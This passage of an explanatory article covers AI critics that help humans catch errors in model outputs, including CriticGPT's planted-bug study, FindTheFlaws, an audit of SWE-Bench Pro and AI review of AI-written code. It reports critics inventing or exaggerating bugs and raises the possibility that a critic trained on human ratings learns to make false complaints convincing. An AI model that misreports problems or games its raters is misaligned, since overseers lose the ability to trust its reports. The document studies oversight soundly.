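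Larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to point out, but they also wrote more helpful critiques. They still seemed able to detect some flawed answers but failed to explain what was wrong with them.

### Planting bugs in ChatGPT's code

McAleese and colleagues trained a critic named CriticGPT to review code. To get programs with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, mostly in Python. The contractors then described each bug as if they had found it in a review, which gave the researchers a reference for judging later reviews.

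Contractors also had to confirm that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, and it is fairly mild. If a critic finds a bug with probability c, it misses it at least once in three attempts with probability

1 − c³

A bug that the critic finds 90% of the time would therefore pass the check 27% of the time. Still, the rule made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find.

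The same contractors then compared four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one made from their own description of the bug. They knew where the bug was, so they could easily see which critiques had found it. A reward model learned to predict their overall ratings, and CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, was trained with PPO to score well with that reward model.

For the human comparison, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's training data reviewed programs in which someone else had planted a bug. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. Raters then saw four reviews of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They judged whether each review found the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained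 invented bugs or trivial complaints.

### Why contractors found fewer bugs

CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ChatGPT when the researchers simply prompted it to review the code. The paper charts the overall catch rates without stating the figures, and its text gives a rate only for a difficult subset. The researchers had trained classifiers to recognise altered code, and this subset was the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics found the planted bug in about 54% of those cases.

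McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews and give three reasons for the shortfall, starting with the most important:

- *Shorter reviews:* contractors made fewer comments than the models did.
- *Missing knowledge:* some programs used Python libraries that the contractors didn't know well.
- *Hard bugs:* some of the planted errors were simply difficult to spot.

The first reason reflects reviewers' habits as much as their ability to spot bugs. A reviewer who finds one serious problem may stop looking, and a longer list of comments is more likely to include any particular bug. Asking contractors for longer reviews might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers did not test this.

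Lack of time is a less likely explanation, because these contractors typically spent five times as long on a program as Wen and colleagues allowed their programmers. Those programmers' tests had often failed to expose a fault. But the bugs were different, so the two studies don't show how much the extra time helped.

A contractor can miss the planted bug and still reject the program because of another fault. The share of planted bugs that contractors missed may therefore overstate the false positive rate, which is the share of these programs they would have accepted.

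### Naturally occurring errors

Planted bugs are more severe than typical ChatGPT errors and harder for people to find. They also resemble the bugs CriticGPT trained on, which gave it an advantage. McAleese and colleagues therefore ran a second test on unaltered code written by ChatGPT. They used only answers that a contractor had already given a low score and found a clear problem in, so these errors were easier for people to find.

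| Reviews compared | Preference for the first | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A tie counts as half a win for each side. The intervals are only 69% confidence intervals; the usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide but still exclude 50%. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for general readers, also gives a figure of 63%, but for the comparison with ChatGPT, not the one with contractors.

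For planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. The smaller preference on natural errors is probably a better guide to ordinary review, but it doesn't measure how often the models caught errors. Raters could prefer a critique because it was clearer or mentioned more problems, even if both critiques had found the main error. They also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, particularly when they had no description of a known bug.

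### Answers that a contractor had called "flawless"

The researchers then ran CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", to look for errors the contractor had missed. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially.

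The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT flagged, not of all the answers called flawless. The paper doesn't report what share CriticGPT flagged. If it flagged a tenth, for example, the confirmed problems would affect 2.4% of the answers called flawless. Most of the tasks did not involve code, so many of the "hundreds of errors" were not bugs in programs.

As a comparison, other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques and gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The difference doesn't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding errors, because the second group seems to have rated such answers in general, whereas the first group rated only those that CriticGPT had flagged as faulty. A critique may also have persuaded some contractors to lower a rating that was right. Neither group's ratings were checked against verified labels. To separate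 these effects, researchers could show the flagged answers to some contractors with the critique and to others without it, then have experts settle each case.

### Invented bugs

CriticGPT's comments were not all correct. One task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly pointed out that this is insecure, because files in a neighbouring directory such as "/safedir2" would also pass. But in the same review, it exaggerated the seriousness of several minor issues.

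In another example, a person had written two functions to encrypt and decrypt text. CriticGPT criticised the name under which the program imported a library. Another of its criticisms was that the program discarded a tag that can reveal whether someone has altered the encrypted text. McAleese and colleagues report that at least one of the comments on this program is invented, but don't say which. Checking such comments takes specialised knowledge that the study's contractors sometimes lacked.

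Raters judged that contractors invented fewer bugs and made fewer trivial complaints than CriticGPT or ChatGPT. CriticGPT did both less often than ChatGPT, but still at a high rate. Models that invented more bugs also tended to find more real ones, since a critique with more comments has more chances to include either.

To control this trade-off, the researchers had CriticGPT write critiques in rounds. In each round, it had to quote another part of the program and comment on it. The reward model scored the possible continuations, and the best ones went on to the next round. From 28 candidates, the procedure chose the critique with the highest value of

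reward model score + m × number of quoted passages

where m sets how much an extra comment is worth. Suppose that a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With m = 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With m = 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. In the main results, CriticGPT made four comments on average.

McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance is best for collecting ratings. Finding out would mean training a separate model with ratings collected at each setting, which they considered too expensive. A made-up example with 200 programs, half of them wrong, shows why the choice matters:

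| | Without a critic | Critic with few false alarms | Critic with many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs accepted | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Correct programs rejected | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Accepted-error share | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Evaluation error rate | 35% | 30% | 40% |

Both critics reduce the number of wrong programs that people accept, but the second leads people to make more mistakes overall. The CriticGPT study can't show which column is closer to the truth. Both of its main test sets contained only programs with known bugs, so it did not measure how often a critique persuades someone to reject a correct program. OpenAI acknowledges that its contractors sometimes gave wrong ratings after reading about an invented problem.

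### People and critics together

In the team condition, contractors began with CriticGPT's critique already filled in and could edit it. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. The resulting reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by contractors working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so the contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments. At the same level of comprehensiveness, teams invented fewer bugs than a model could at any setting of m.

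Raters preferred human-CriticGPT teams to unaided contractors 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT alone to unaided contractors 62.8% of the time. The gap is small enough to be chance, so the study doesn't show whether raters preferred CriticGPT with or without a human editor.

An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to measuring whether critics improve people's verdicts. McAleese and colleagues took difficult programming-contest problems and paired a program that passed all the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and could not run the code. On the harder problems, they had trouble telling the two apart. Seeing a critique of each program did not help them significantly.

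The researchers suspect that the programs were too hard for the critic. They sampled many attempts to get a correct solution to each problem but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure described above. The result is still important because the contest problems are much like those Wen and colleagues used, and every verdict has a gold label. It means that a critic can find many planted bugs and still not help with programs that are hard to judge.

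### A critic trained on human ratings

The contractors' reviews are good evidence that people miss many errors in AI-written code, but they don't show that RLHF made those errors harder to see. ChatGPT had gone through RLHF before it wrote the programs, and the study has no code from a version before RLHF for comparison. Contractors might have missed just as many bugs in that code.

The contractors also weren't the best reviewers OpenAI could have found. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform the models. The researchers chose this group because it was representative of the experienced contractors who supply OpenAI's training data, which makes the result relevant to RLHF in particular. The programs were short, and each planted bug was confined to one place. A fault that depends on how several files interact could be harder for both people and AI critics to find.

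The problem CriticGPT was meant to solve can also affect its own training. It learned from contractors' ratings, so if contractors can't tell a false complaint from a true one, it may learn to make false complaints convincing. The planted bugs give partial protection, since a rater who knows the bug can recognise a critique that misses it. But a critique usually contains several comments, and the rater has no known bug to check the others against. Raters agreed with one another much more about whether a critique included the planted bug than about its other qualities.

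The measured fall in invented bugs from ChatGPT to CriticGPT depends on the same kind of judgement. The count would fall if CriticGPT invented fewer bugs, but also if its invented bugs were harder to spot. Nothing in the study suggests that they became harder to spot, but it has no independent check to rule this out. Experts could provide one by testing each comment against the running program.

Better ratings may not lead to a better policy. McAleese and colleagues assumed that they would, but did not train a policy on ratings collected with a critic's help. They warn that a critic could introduce new, consistent biases, which could make RLHF less effective. They also note that a single critique may be weaker than a longer exchange such as debate. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to build such critics into its rating process.

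### Newer models against experts

Critics have improved since CriticGPT. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents datasets of long solutions in which experts marked the errors. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Eight models judged whether solutions were correct and named any error they found. The newest, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, date from spring 2025, so current models may do better.

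The table gives the share of flawed items for which the best model, or the experts, named the right error.

| Material | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Arguments that misjudge a program | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Arguments that judge a program correctly for a wrong reason | 40.1% | 26.4% |
| Sentences about US law | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Sentences about surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |
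| Sentences about Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% |

The medical result is the most striking. A model made these errors on its own, on questions chosen because models found them difficult. The expert figure comes from one clinician, while several clinicians had established which answers were wrong. When only judging whether answers were right or wrong, the clinician had an F1 score of 0.55. F1 combines the share of correct answers that a judge accepts with the share of accepted answers that are correct. The best model scored 0.94, and accepting all 222 answers, 62 of which were correct, would have scored 0.44.

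For surgery, a majority vote of three clinicians did about as well as the best model. The two medical datasets differ in other ways, but the contrast is a reason not to treat one reviewer's performance as the best humans can do. Experts also matched the best model at deciding whether programs were correct, scoring 0.984 against the model's 0.981. The table somewhat favours the models because it uses the best of eight for each task, and another AI model judged whether the models' descriptions of an error matched the experts'.

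People and models both did worst on arguments that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. Even the best model named the fault in these arguments less than half the time, and a rater who looks only at the verdict would have no reason to object to them. GPT-4o was about as good as several other models at spotting flawed science solutions but worse at explaining what was wrong with them, which would limit its use as a critic. Recchia and colleagues tested people and models separately, so their results don't show how much a model's critique would help an expert.

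Models can also find faults in work that people have published. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test of programming ability. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions; this process identified 200 as broken. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken.

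The automatic filter led OpenAI to many faults that had been in the benchmark since its release, but the engineers then found more of them than the agents did. The gap was largest for tests that checked too little, so that incomplete programs could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The engineers were trained in what to look for and could consult the AI analysis after forming their own opinion, which is a much stronger form of human review than one contractor working alone. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same way, so the audit doesn't show how many faults the filter missed.

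Newer critics can test software as well as read it. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how the security firm used an OpenAI model to test zlib, a widely used data compression library. The model set up fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, and the fuzzing produced several findings. Trail of Bits estimates that the setup would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. In July 2026 the firm was still reporting the findings privately to zlib's maintainers, so outsiders couldn't yet judge how serious they were. Because the findings came from running the code, they are weak evidence about what a careful reader would have missed.

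### Review when AI writes most of the code

AI critics now check code as part of ordinary work. In August 2025, Google added one to its coding agent Jules that reviews every proposed change before the user sees it (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025, *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*). Such a critic can remove many errors, but the user still has to catch any that it misses or that Jules fails to fix.

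In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how human review changed at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

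| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards, so the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without commenting as before.

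A reviewer who approves code without commenting may have read it and found nothing wrong. AI-authored changes received slightly more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same person in the same month, and were about as likely to get a human review, so the company's problem was the volume of code rather than special trust in AI's work.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, developers can fix a bug or undo the change that caused it only after someone notices the bug, and these measures covered a short period. The study did not count bugs that reviewers missed, so it cannot show whether the AI reviewers made up for the people who no longer reviewed the code. It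 also followed only one company, which had unusually generous AI budgets.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code has grown and human review comments per line have fallen. That ratio would fall even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before. Their evidence from inside the laboratories is anecdotal but more direct. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying he "barely" looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, the laboratory would have to hold back any release that depended on the work until they could.
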